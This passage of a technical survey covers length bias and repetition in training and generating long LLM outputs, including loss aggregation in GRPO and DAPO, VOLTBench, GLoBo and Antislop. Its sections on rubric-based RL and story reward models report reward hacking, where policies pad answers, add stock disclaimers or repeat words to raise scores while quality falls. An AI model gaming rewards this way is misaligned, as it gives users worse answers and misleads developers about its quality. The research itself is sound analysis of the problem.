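| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 91% |

With the token average, a repetitive passage in a bad answer gets the same penalty per token whether the answer is short or long. Each token in a good long answer also gets full reinforcement.

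DAPO treats excessive length separately, through the reward. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, and an answer of L tokens then gets a penalty:

if L ≤ 16,384: penalty = 0

if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480: penalty = (16,384 − L) / 4,096

if L > 20,480: penalty = −1

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore receives a reward of 0.5. The developers first tried leaving truncated answers out of the loss, because the length limit can cut off sound reasoning before it reaches a conclusion.

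The developers added their changes to GRPO one after another and measured accuracy on AIME problems. Leaving out truncated answers raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, and changing the update limits raised it to 38%. The gradual penalty brought it to 41%, the token average to 42%, and better prompt selection to 50%. The one-point gain from the token average could easily be chance, but they value that change mainly because it makes training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

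### Conflicting advice in 2026

Token averaging is also biased, because it gives longer answers more weight. If one of the two answers in the table is good and the other is bad, the 5,000-token answer gets 91% of the weight and the 500-token answer gets the rest, so the update mostly discourages the long answer if it is bad and mostly reinforces it if it is good. *EviRover* (2026) gives this as a reason to average per answer when training agents, and adds that a few very long outputs can dominate the update.

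In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that averages the loss over tokens separately for answers with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. Long bad answers no longer get a weaker penalty per token than short bad ones, and a difference in length between good and bad answers no longer changes the relative weight of the two sets.

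They tested the three rules with two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Neither of the older rules was consistently better. The balanced rule had the best final accuracy in three of the four cases. Its largest lead was with the Qwen3-1.7B model trained on DAPO's problems, where it reached 47.0%, compared with 44.8% for averaging per answer and 43.6% for averaging over tokens. The other two leads were only about 0.3 points.

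Some practical advice contradicts the diagnosis of Liu, Chen and colleagues. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recommends averaging per answer when length gradually grows but accuracy doesn't. Verma's explanation is that token averaging spreads the penalty thinly over long wrong answers. But the table shows that averaging per answer is what weakens the penalty on each of their tokens. The advice could still work in runs where the good answers in a group are longer than the bad ones, because token averaging strengthens the push towards the good answers and averaging per answer would reduce it.

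### Corrections that could harm long writing

DPO with a length term would cause the most obvious problem. Suppose a user asks for about 8,000 tokens, and the preferred answer has 8,000 tokens while the rejected one has 6,000. With α at 0.01, the length term adds 20 to z, and the pair's weight at the start of training falls to about two in a billion. The model would learn almost nothing from a good text of the right length. A smaller α would let the model learn from the pair but would still favour short answers regardless of the request.

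However, Park and colleagues note that the derivation works for any penalty, so a developer could replace |y| with the distance from the requested length. The pair's starting weight in this example would then be 0.73 with α at 0.0005. Park's team tested only a penalty on length itself.

LD-DPO would reduce what a model can learn from the later parts of a long text, where it is likely to repeat itself or become incoherent. In a pair of answers with 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, it reduces the weight of the last three quarters of the longer answer. This would affect LongDPO's pairs less, because they compare single sections of at most 2,048 tokens. SimPO gives each token in an 8,000-token answer a quarter of the weight of a token in a 2,000-token one, though it doesn't favour short answers as such. LongWriter found a similar weighting harmful in SFT.

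GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so each token in a long answer gets a weaker gradient, whether the answer is good or bad. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports the effect in a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and dividing by length pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. The developers switched to dividing by a constant. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses token averaging for a model designed to give both short and long answers, because the long ones would otherwise get weaker gradients.

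The choice of divisor matters less if every answer in a group is close to the requested length, because every rule then weights their tokens almost equally. But it still affects how much weight each request gets. With a constant divisor, a group of 10,000-word texts has about twenty times the total weight of a group of 500-word texts, so a developer who wants a model to handle both may need to adjust the mix of prompts.

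An overlong penalty is harmless if it starts above the longest text anyone will request. DAPO's penalty starts at 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,600 words, so it would not affect a 10,000-word report but would penalize a 15,000-word one. Leaving truncated answers out of the loss is riskier in writing than in mathematics, because the model would get no penalty for repeating itself until it reaches the cap, which is one of the worst failures in long writing.

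## Length growth when training on rubrics and on a story reward model

Training can lengthen a model's answers even when the reward doesn't count words. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with such a reward to train a chat model on medical questions. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or from roughly 350 words to 950.

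The reward came from rubrics, which here are checklists of weighted items for judging answers to one prompt. An LLM judge decides which items an answer meets, and the reward is their total weight divided by the total weight of all items on the list. The team, mostly from the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with ready-made rubrics. The model received only the prompts, not the rubrics.

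### A checklist with five items

Suppose someone asks how Trieste became a major port, and the rubric has five items of equal weight:

- gives 1719 as the year of the free port
- names at least three goods that merchants traded there
- mentions the railway of 1857
- explains what happened to the port's trade after 1918
- contains no false statements

A correct two-sentence answer about the free port meets the item on 1719 and the one on false statements, so its reward is 0.4. Three more sentences could cover the goods, the railway and the decline, and raise the reward to 1. If one of them contained a false statement, the reward would be 0.8, still twice that of the short answer. More false statements would not lower the reward further, because the answer has already failed the item on false statements.

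Once an answer mentions the railway, it keeps the credit for that however much text is added. More text can only help with the four items that ask for content and only hurt with the one that forbids errors. If every item on the checklist were something to avoid, a longer answer would have no advantage, and an empty one would get full marks.

The model also has to guess what is on the list. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a new item and a 5% chance of introducing the first false statement. On average, it gains 0.02 points and loses 0.01, so adding it raises the expected score. A sentence that is superfluous but not false doesn't lower the score.

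The real rubrics were even more one-sided. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items about things a response should include, such as disclaimers or a particular style, carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about errors or other things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

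### More statements and more errors

Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. The table shows their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Before training | After training |
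|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The factual correctness scale is based on the number of errors, so the fall in the rating doesn't mean that each statement became less reliable. An answer with one or two errors gets a 5, and an answer with three or four gets a 3. If 5% of a model's statements are false, an answer with 20 statements has one error on average, and an answer with 60 has three. The longer answer would be rated two points lower, even though its statements are equally reliable.

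The data fit this explanation. On a given prompt, meeting more of the presence items correlated with making more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the proportion of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). The model also met a slightly larger share of the items on verified correctness, up from 36.2% to 39.1%. Someone reading the longer answers would still see more false medical statements.

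### How much of the extra text was padding

Some of the added length was useful. Completeness improved, and the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written checklists, rose from 0.214 to 0.316.

But the extra text met far fewer checklist items per character than the original answers did. The original answers met 27.6% of the presence items in 2,086 characters, or about 13 percentage points per 1,000 characters. The next 3,692 characters added 14.9 points, or about 4 per 1,000. Some decline is normal, because a good short answer starts with the obvious points. The share of safety-disclaimer items met rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can often satisfy those items by adding advice to see a doctor to every answer.

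The low rating for conciseness also suggests padding, but the judges' instructions encouraged a low rating. They warned against padding and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. No human readers compared the two sets of answers. The ratings therefore support the view that much of the added text was unnecessary, but they don't show how much readers would have wanted to cut.

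### Why the link is a correlation

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same 500 prompts at eight points in training. Within a prompt, length correlated at 0.525 with the share of presence items met and at −0.005 with the share of avoidance items met. Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for differences in prompt difficulty, but not for the effect of training. Answers got longer and met more items as training went on, so length and the share of items met would be correlated even if they had separate causes.

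The flat result for the avoidance items is also hard to interpret, because they carried less than a tenth of the weight and the model could gain little reward by satisfying them. The researchers say they have not established causation, and propose changing the weights or adding more avoidance items. If answers then stayed short, that would be much stronger evidence that the one-sided checklists caused the growth.

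The choice of judge during training also affected length. The run described so far used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the three leading models on 92% of items. The researchers repeated the run with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with them on 83% of the medical items and 76% of the science items. They also trained on science questions with both judges.

| Questions and training judge | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
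|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

In both subjects, training with the weaker judge produced longer and worse answers. GPT-4o-mini often marked a rubric item as met when an answer only touched on it, which may have increased the reward for mentioning many topics briefly. But science answers from the model trained with GPT-4o-mini grew less and lost more quality than medical answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, so length can't account for the whole decline. Growth of 4.1 times would bring the average medical answer close to the 2,000-token cap, which may have prevented further growth. The team trained each version only once.

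### Repetition in short stories

A model can also pad a text without making it longer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, training on a fixed rubric raised the repetition score by 18%, even though a cap of 1,024 tokens kept the stories short. Some stories also contained stray symbols or words from other languages. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model levelled off at 55% to 65%.

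In the method that reduced repetition, a frozen copy of the original model compares each story with the seven others in its group, one criterion at a time, and the reward is the share of comparisons the story wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, and each new criterion gets half of the total weight. The researchers chose this interval after training models on one criterion each. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

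The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the stories in it can't all score higher by getting longer, although a longer story may beat a shorter one. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. The researchers did not measure repetition with only one of the two changes, so it isn't clear which one reduced repetition.

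### GPT-5 as the source of the reward

A general score from an LLM judge can also lead to longer outputs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. In one version, GPT-5 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 10. In other versions, part of the reward came from rule-based checks, such as verifying a number or running code. The researchers report that outputs were 30% longer after training with GPT-5's scores than after training partly with rule-based checks.

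Their average lengths, reported without a unit, suggest a larger difference. In RLAR, the team's own system, a language model chooses or writes a suitable reward for each request.

| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5's scores | 203 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 142 | 986 |
| Rewards designed by people | 77 | 693 |

Training on GPT-5's scores produced outputs 43% and 48% longer than training with RLAR, and more than twice as long as training with human-designed rewards. Feng and colleagues take this to confirm that LLM judges are biased towards wordiness.

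Some of the extra text may have been useful working rather than padding, since Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 32% to 92% when it trained on GPT-5's scores. Both models also got their highest chat ratings with this reward, but GPT-5 gave those ratings as well as the training scores. Separate lengths for each kind of task would help to identify padding, because a translation should need much less extra text than a mathematical solution.

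### Higher rewards for worse stories

A policy can also exploit a reward model trained on human preferences, even though such a model has no checklist. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, researchers at the health company Sword Health and their colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between stories. The reward model's scores for the stories kept rising over 200 training steps, but the policy's score on a separate benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

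The researchers treat a rising reward and a falling benchmark score as the sign of reward hacking. This sign is useful because the policy never trains on the benchmark, so a habit that only the reward model scores highly shouldn't raise the benchmark score. But it doesn't identify the habit. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and this loss of variety may have lowered the benchmark score as much as padding did.

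### Penalties written during training

The researchers' procedure for adding penalties during training, called Dynalize, works like this:

1. Every five steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories. It sees their rewards and whether each scored above or below its group's average.
2. It looks for faults in the stories that scored above average, since training reinforces those, and describes a fault in a way that a judge can check in a single story.
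3. If the fault appears in stories for at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it, the description becomes a new penalty. At most one is added each time.
4. A smaller model checks every new story against all the current penalties.
5. A penalty is dropped when none of the sampled stories triggers it.

The reward for each story is:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 · number of penalties triggered

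Suppose one story scores 12.4 but triggers three penalties, and another scores 11.5 and triggers none. After the penalties, their rewards are 10.9 and 11.5, so training favours the second story even though the reward model scored it lower.

Five of the 15 penalties in the story run mention length or padding. At step 25, GLM 5.2 described stories of well over 2,000 words that added scenes and epilogues the prompt didn't call for. At step 30, it described plots that kept adding villains or confrontations to repeat the same display of power. The penalties for repeated epilogues and sentimental endings followed at steps 45 and 50. At step 175, it flagged invented logs and documents that interrupted the story, and at step 180, chains of revelations in which every explanation led to another question.

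The penalty from step 45 was a new version of the one from step 25. The earlier version must have lapsed, which happens only when no sampled story triggers it, so the habit seems to have returned once it was no longer penalized.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Average reward-model score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
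| With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The reward model scores stories from the run without penalties 1.26 points higher, but the benchmark favours the run with Dynalize by 5.7 points. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1.26-point lead corresponds to a prediction that people will prefer the stories from the run without penalties 78% of the time.

GLM 5.2 also served as the benchmark's judge, so the stories may have scored higher partly because they avoided faults that this model penalizes. In a separate counselling test, two other judges confirmed Dynalize's advantage, but the researchers did not repeat this check for stories.

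The penalties are good evidence that the reward model sometimes rewarded padding, since their descriptions mention repeated scenes and endings that added nothing. They are weaker evidence of how often it did so, because the instructions to GLM 5.2 listed "length inflation" first among the typical faults to look for. The paper also doesn't report how the average length of the stories changed.

### Retraining the reward model

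Instead of adding penalties for the known faults, the researchers tried correcting the reward model in the counselling test, where the policy writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from replies generated during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

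The reward again rose throughout, while the score on an external counselling benchmark rose at first and then fell. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem, since it was 78.61% for the new reward model and 78.48% for the old one. The preferred replies also had to rank in the top quarter by the old model's scores, so the new model probably inherited any biases that the penalties had missed.

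Most of the faults GLM 5.2 found in this run were new, although replies with several questions at once appeared again. One of the new penalties was for overly short replies, such as "Night.", that ended a conversation without acknowledging anything the patient had said.

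## VOLTBench, repetition and lost coherence in very long outputs

Most of the experiments so far tested texts of up to about 10,000 words. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for up to 100,000 words and repeated every request. Their benchmark, VOLTBench, measures the length and quality of a model's answers, and how much the length varies between answers to the same request. The team, mostly from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also examined the ways long texts go wrong and developed a method to keep a model writing without training it.

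### Five answers to each request

VOLTBench requests ask for 5 to 500 sections of about 200 words each. Some call for prose, such as a novel in chapters, a diary or a floor-by-floor description of a building. Others call for structured material that software can check, such as a library of Python functions. Each model answers five times, and two of the measures are:

variation = standard deviation of the lengths / average length

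length accuracy = 100 · max(0, 1 − |average length − target| / target)

If a model with a target of 20,000 words writes 10,000 half the time and 30,000 the other half, its length accuracy is a perfect 100, but its variation is 50%. An LLM judge rates the prose on the six criteria from LongBench-Write, and the benchmark reports the average as a percentage. The table shows some results for a 100-chapter novel with a target of 20,000 words.

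| Model | Average words | Variation | Average chapters | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45.0 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 20.7 | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4.3 | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7.0 | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 10.3 | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2.0 | 88.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest variation because it wrote almost nothing every time. It wrote far more in *HelloBench*, so its short answers here were probably due more to the form of the request than to a limit on how much it could write.

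Earlier benchmarks ran each request once. He and colleagues put the maximum length at about 8,000 for *LIFEBench* and about 16,000 for *HelloBench*. Two benchmarks are named LongGenBench. LongDPO used one, and the other joins questions from existing datasets and requires one long answer to all of them. Repeating a request adds little if the model always stops early. When He and colleagues ran a 16,000-word request from *HelloBench* ten times, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 913 words, with a standard deviation of only 174.

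### Why the ranking doesn't show that length lowers quality

The model with the longest stories in the table has the lowest rating, which He and colleagues describe as a trade-off between length and quality. But LongWriter-8B and DeepSeek-R1 differ in much more than the length of their answers. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger and was trained differently, so it might also write better at equal length. The judged texts also differed in scope, with about 45 chapters in one and about four in the other. Judging by the decimals, each rating comes from only five stories.

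Following one model across different requests gives better evidence. Each cell below shows the average number of words and the rating.

| Chapters requested | LongWriter-8B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 587 / 92.7% | 590 / 97.3% | 923 / 98.0% | 495 / 95.3% |
| 20 | 3,713 / 72.0% | 2,068 / 92.0% | 1,853 / 93.3% | 915 / 92.0% |
| 50 | 5,148 / 74.7% | 5,526 / 77.3% | 830 / 90.7% | 1,367 / 89.3% |
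| 100 | 6,320 / 66.7% | 959 / 86.7% | 1,198 / 93.3% | 445 / 86.7% |
| 200 | 6,353 / 66.0% | 5,594 / 80.7% | 1,360 / 92.7% | 571 / 86.0% |
| 500 | 50,604 / 62.0% | 3,670 / 82.7% | 1,018 / 94.7% | 516 / 78.7% |

LongWriter-8B's rating fell by 26 points between 5 and 100 chapters as its stories grew to more than ten times the length. GPT-4o mini's ratings are more informative because the length of its stories went up and down while the requests kept getting larger. Its rating dropped to 77.3% when the stories averaged about 5,500 words, recovered to 86.7% when they shrank to under 1,000, and dropped again when they returned to about 5,600.

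The size of the request also affects the rating. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 500 words whether the user asked for 5 or 500 chapters, yet its rating fell from 95.3% to 78.7%. A 500-word answer to a request for 500 chapters can lose points for relevance and depth. Some of LongWriter-8B's decline may have the same cause.

A different task reversed the order of the models. When asked for a 20,000-word novel without specified chapters, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24,068 words and a rating of 94.3%, while LongWriter-8B averaged 502 words and 75.3%. The longest texts had the highest rating on this task. This result needs caution because the paper also reports that Qwen2.5-7B consistently fell short of the longer targets in the free-form tests. It further reports that 69% of the three-word sequences in the model's outputs were repeats, but doesn't specify the task. If the novels were that repetitive, the judge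 greatly overrated them.

LongWriter-8B scored lower on two structured tasks than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model. It scored 32.6% against 92.4% on a library of 100 Python functions, and 82.0% against 85.0% on mathematical formulas. Training on long prose may therefore have weakened some other skills, as *HelloBench*'s summarising results also suggested.

### Skipped chapters and early endings

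Models failed about half the time when asked for up to 50 sections, and every model failed when asked for more. Some stopped early, often with a closing remark to the user. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for 40 diary entries but wrote three short chapters of a fantasy story, followed by an invented question from the user. In another, it wrote the first ten chapters in order, then skipped to Chapter 40 and ended the story there.

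Models also failed to follow many instructions about particular sections. The researchers chose some sections at random and required each to begin with a certain letter, contain a keyword or follow a theme. In the 500-section version, 100 sections had such a requirement, and no model met more than 40.

He et al. suggest that models stop early because the context overflows and the instruction drops out of it. That can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 445 words, which is far too little text to fill its context.

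The researchers also looked inside the models for signs of failure. To predict the next token, a language model gives each earlier token an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. The researchers averaged the weights on the tokens that state the requirements and plotted this average as the text grew. While a model wrote its sections in order, the average peaked at the start of each one. In one diary by Qwen2.5-3B, the peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens, the average fell almost to zero and the text became repetitive. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average had an unusually high peak around token 750, just before the text jumped to the last section.

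These patterns could help detect failures, but they may not cause them. A model may refer back to the instruction because it is starting a new section. A repetitive passage would then lack peaks because it has no new headings. The average attention weight on any early token also tends to shrink as the text grows, because the weights across all tokens must sum to 1. The researchers treat the patterns as correlations.

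### GLoBo, which prompts the model with the next heading

The team's remedy, GLoBo, changes the scores from which the model's token probabilities are calculated, while the model is writing:

1. Until the last section begins, it sets the probability of the end token to zero and blocks phrases such as "I hope these".
2. Once a section has reached its target length, it waits for a full stop or a line break and then strongly raises the scores of the tokens in the next heading.
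3. If no break comes within about 100 more tokens, it raises them anyway.

For a text without headings, GLoBo sets checkpoints every 300 to 500 tokens, where it encourages a sentence or paragraph break.

LongWriter had also blocked the end token, and its model repeated itself. GLoBo gives the model a new heading to write under whenever a section is full, which may be why it avoids repetition. But He and colleagues did not test the headings and the blocked end token separately.

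With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words and 88 chapters for the 100-chapter novel, compared with 445 words and 10 chapters without it. The quality rating was 86.7% in both cases. When asked for 500 chapters, the model averaged 59,534 words with GLoBo and was rated 82.0%, compared with 516 words and 78.7% without it. The model's parameters are the same in both conditions, so this is the closest VOLTBench comes to changing length alone, and the ratings did not fall. But an LLM judge might miss contradictions between distant chapters, and the shorter texts probably lost points for being incomplete.

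Three people also rated 100 texts from four systems on a scale from 1 to 10. GLoBo averaged 8.2 for coherence, compared with 7.0 for Qwen2.5-7B alone, 6.5 for LongWriter-8B and 8.7 for DeepSeek-R1. On LongBench-Write's longest requests, GLoBo scored 89.9 for length and 86.8 for quality, compared with 90.3 and 81.6 for LongWriter-9B-DPO. GLoBo slowed generation by 11%.

GLoBo's text was 35 times as long as the base model's, and variation fell by only about 18%, from 17.0% to 14.0%. The paper's abstract is misleading because it reports a 148% increase in average length and a 69% reduction in variation over the base model, when these figures compare GLoBo with LongWriter-8B.

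Two tables also give different length accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on the same 100-section task, 1.7% and 48.3%. The average lengths, 445 and 15,651 words, are exactly the same in the tests with and without random sampling, which is very unlikely. The large increase in length is plausible because GLoBo prevents the model from stopping, but the exact figures need an independent test.

### How a loop starts and keeps going

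In one VOLTBench story, the first 18 chapters were normal. Chapters 19 and 20 degenerated into ungrammatical strings of loosely related words, and chapter 21 endlessly repeated phrases such as "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered".

Holtzman and colleagues described such loops in an influential 2020 paper. According to *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), the paper showed that text becomes bland and repetitive when software searches for the most probable continuation. Developers then turned to sampling, which sometimes picks a less probable token and so can break the loop.

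*Learning to Break the Loop* explains how a repetition loop starts. A sentence the model has just written was probable in that context, so it may well be probable again. The earlier text also gives the model a pattern to copy, and each copy makes another more likely. Sentences that were probable to begin with, such as ordinary ones from books or Wikipedia, reached very high probabilities after a few repeats.

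An invented example shows why this matters more in long texts. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 repeats the one before it, a first repeat has a 30% chance of leading to a second, and a second has a 70% chance of leading to a third. Any given sentence then has a 0.021% chance of starting a run of three repeats. The chance that a text contains such a run is about 1% for 50 sentences and about 10% for 500. If each further repeat has a 99% chance, the loop continues for about another 100 sentences on average.

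Later work examines why models learn this behaviour. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces it to repetition in the training data. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, while randomly hiding repeated words from its attention. The model's text still contained some inappropriate repeats but did not loop endlessly, which suggests that self-reinforcement is at least partly learned. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain about the next token, and that smaller models do so more often. This could explain some loops in long texts, where a model may run out of material before it reaches the requested length. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on reading text from images, also concludes that the way software picks tokens is not the only cause of repetition.

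VOLTBench's results support that conclusion. Reducing the randomness of Qwen2.5-7B's sampling did not get it to complete 50 sections, and increasing the randomness made severe loops more common. The increase in loops seems to contradict the older advice to sample more randomly. One possible explanation is that an unlikely word can lead to text the model can't continue sensibly, and it then starts repeating itself.

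### Four faults that need different checks

A long text can repeat itself in the same words or in new ones, contradict itself, or go off topic. The examples below come from an imaginary history of Trieste.

| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | "The port grew quickly. The port grew quickly. The port grew quickly." | Count repeated word sequences |
| Paraphrased repetition | "In 1719 the emperor made Trieste a free port." Later: "It was Charles VI who, in 1719, granted the city this privilege." | Compare the meanings of passages |
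| Contradiction | "The railway from Vienna opened in 1857." Later: "Until the first train arrived in 1870, goods came by cart." | Extract statements and check them against each other |
| Topic drift | A section on the coffee trade turns into instructions for drying beans in Brazil. | Compare each section with the request and its heading |

Loops are the easiest to measure, using the share of four-word sequences that are repeats. The first example has 12 words and therefore nine overlapping four-word sequences. Only four of these are different, so 56% are repeats. With GLoBo, the share was 2.7%, compared with 68.7% for the base model. He and colleagues also divide the number of different words by the total number. This ratio falls as a text grows, because common words recur, so it's a poor way to compare texts of different lengths. Paech and colleagues reduce the problem by also calculating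 the ratio within windows of 500 words or tokens.

The two sentences about the free port share no four-word sequence, so a count of repeated sequences would miss the repetition. A language model can turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and software can flag passages with very similar embeddings. LongWriter-Zero's format reward included a check for overlap in meaning. The similarity threshold is hard to choose because a writer may have a good reason to return to an earlier point in the conclusion.

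The embeddings of the two railway sentences would also be similar even though their dates conflict, so detecting the contradiction requires comparing the dates. A text with 200 factual statements has 19,900 possible pairs, so it is more practical to find earlier statements on the same subject and have a language model check only those, as LongDPO did. This can still miss conflicts that appear only when three or more statements are combined.

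A text can drift from its topic gradually, with each paragraph following sensibly from the one before. Comparing neighbouring paragraphs would then miss the drift, so every section needs checking against the original request. VOLTBench's keyword requirement makes this check easy to automate, but a text can contain the keyword and still be about something else.

### Remedies while writing and in training

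Software can discourage repetition as the model writes, or developers can train the model to avoid it. The simplest method during writing, a repetition penalty, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. On VOLTBench's 100-chapter task, the penalty raised Qwen2.5-7B's average length from 445 words to 2,967, but the rating fell from 86.7% to 76.7%. The longer text may account for some of the loss, though three other methods produced texts of 2,701 to 4,470 words with ratings of 83.9% to 85.0%. The penalty probably also discourages words that a text needs to repeat, such as "Trieste" in a history of Trieste. DRY, a more selective method, penalizes only repeated sequences, so it stops verbatim loops but not paraphrases.

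Paech and colleagues studied a different kind of repetition, in which a model overuses certain phrases across many texts. They compared 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, with human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as frequent in the model's stories as in the human writing. A reader of one story might not mind the name, but a long novel can repeat the same stock phrases in chapter after chapter.

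Their Antislop sampler checks the text against a list of banned phrases. When a phrase appears, the software goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again:

new probability = old probability · 10^(−10s)

The setting s runs from 0, which allows the phrase, to 1, which in effect forbids it. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, but the user wants an essay about tapestries. At some point in the essay, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the best alternative, "mural", has 0.0005. Setting s to 0.2 lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so if the sampler excludes any token less than 10% as likely as the top one, it excludes "mural" and keeps "tapestry". In an ordinary story, other words would be more plausible, and the sampler would choose one of them.

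The sampler removed every banned phrase in the main test and slightly raised the writing score. But backtracking reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

To avoid this drawback, the researchers trained the model itself to prefer alternatives to the banned phrases. Each training example for their method, FTPO, contains the text up to where a banned phrase would begin, one rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. FTPO stops raising an alternative's score once it exceeds the rejected token's score by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the scores of other tokens. The table compares FTPO with DPO on the same data. The long-story score comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged stories of about 30,000 tokens written over several turns.

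| Gemma-3-12B | Long-story score | Vocabulary diversity | Banned phrases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.3 | 100 | – |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 47.5 | 101 | 92% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 52.3 | 95 | 83% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 36.6 | 91 | 82% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 26.9 | 74 | 81% |

DPO removed most of the phrases, but with the larger list it nearly halved the long-story score. The researchers link the decline to more repetition and less varied vocabulary, so training against one kind of repetition seems to have worsened another. FTPO also depends on its safeguards. In a separate test, it scored 67.9 for writing with the standard settings but 19.6 when training continued past the margin.

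The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to DPO, which used a β of 0.1. Raising β to 1 reduced the damage, but DPO then removed fewer phrases. LLM judges gave all the quality scores, and the sampler itself has no score for long stories.

Changes made while the model is writing are easy to adjust or switch off, and they can't damage the model. They work best on faults that software can recognise, such as a repeated sequence or a missing heading. Training can in principle teach a model to avoid repeating an idea or contradicting itself, but only if the training signal detects those faults. FTPO's signal doesn't, because it only compares single tokens at the start of banned phrases.

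### How much current models can write

Most of the models in VOLTBench date from 2024 and 2025, and current models have much higher output limits. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum of 128,000 tokens per answer, the same as Claude Fable 5.1's limit. TrustList's directory listing *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the same limit for the newer version, released in November 2026. Google lists 65,536 tokens for the Gemini 3 models that preceded Gemini 4.

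According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, 128,000 tokens would be roughly 77,000 to 102,000 words, and 65,536 tokens roughly 39,000 to 52,000. Other companies' models divide text into tokens somewhat differently. Any reasoning that counts towards the limit also leaves less room for the answer.

Answers can still be much shorter than the limit. In a forum post titled *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a developer reports that a Gemini 3 model stopped at around 4,000 tokens, although Google's software showed the higher limit. One report can't show how common this is or whether the model itself ended the text.

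OpenAI is also making default answers shorter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that Astra writes more concisely by default and OpenAI suggests reconsidering prompts that ask for concise answers. Neither change shows how well the model writes when a user wants 20,000 words.

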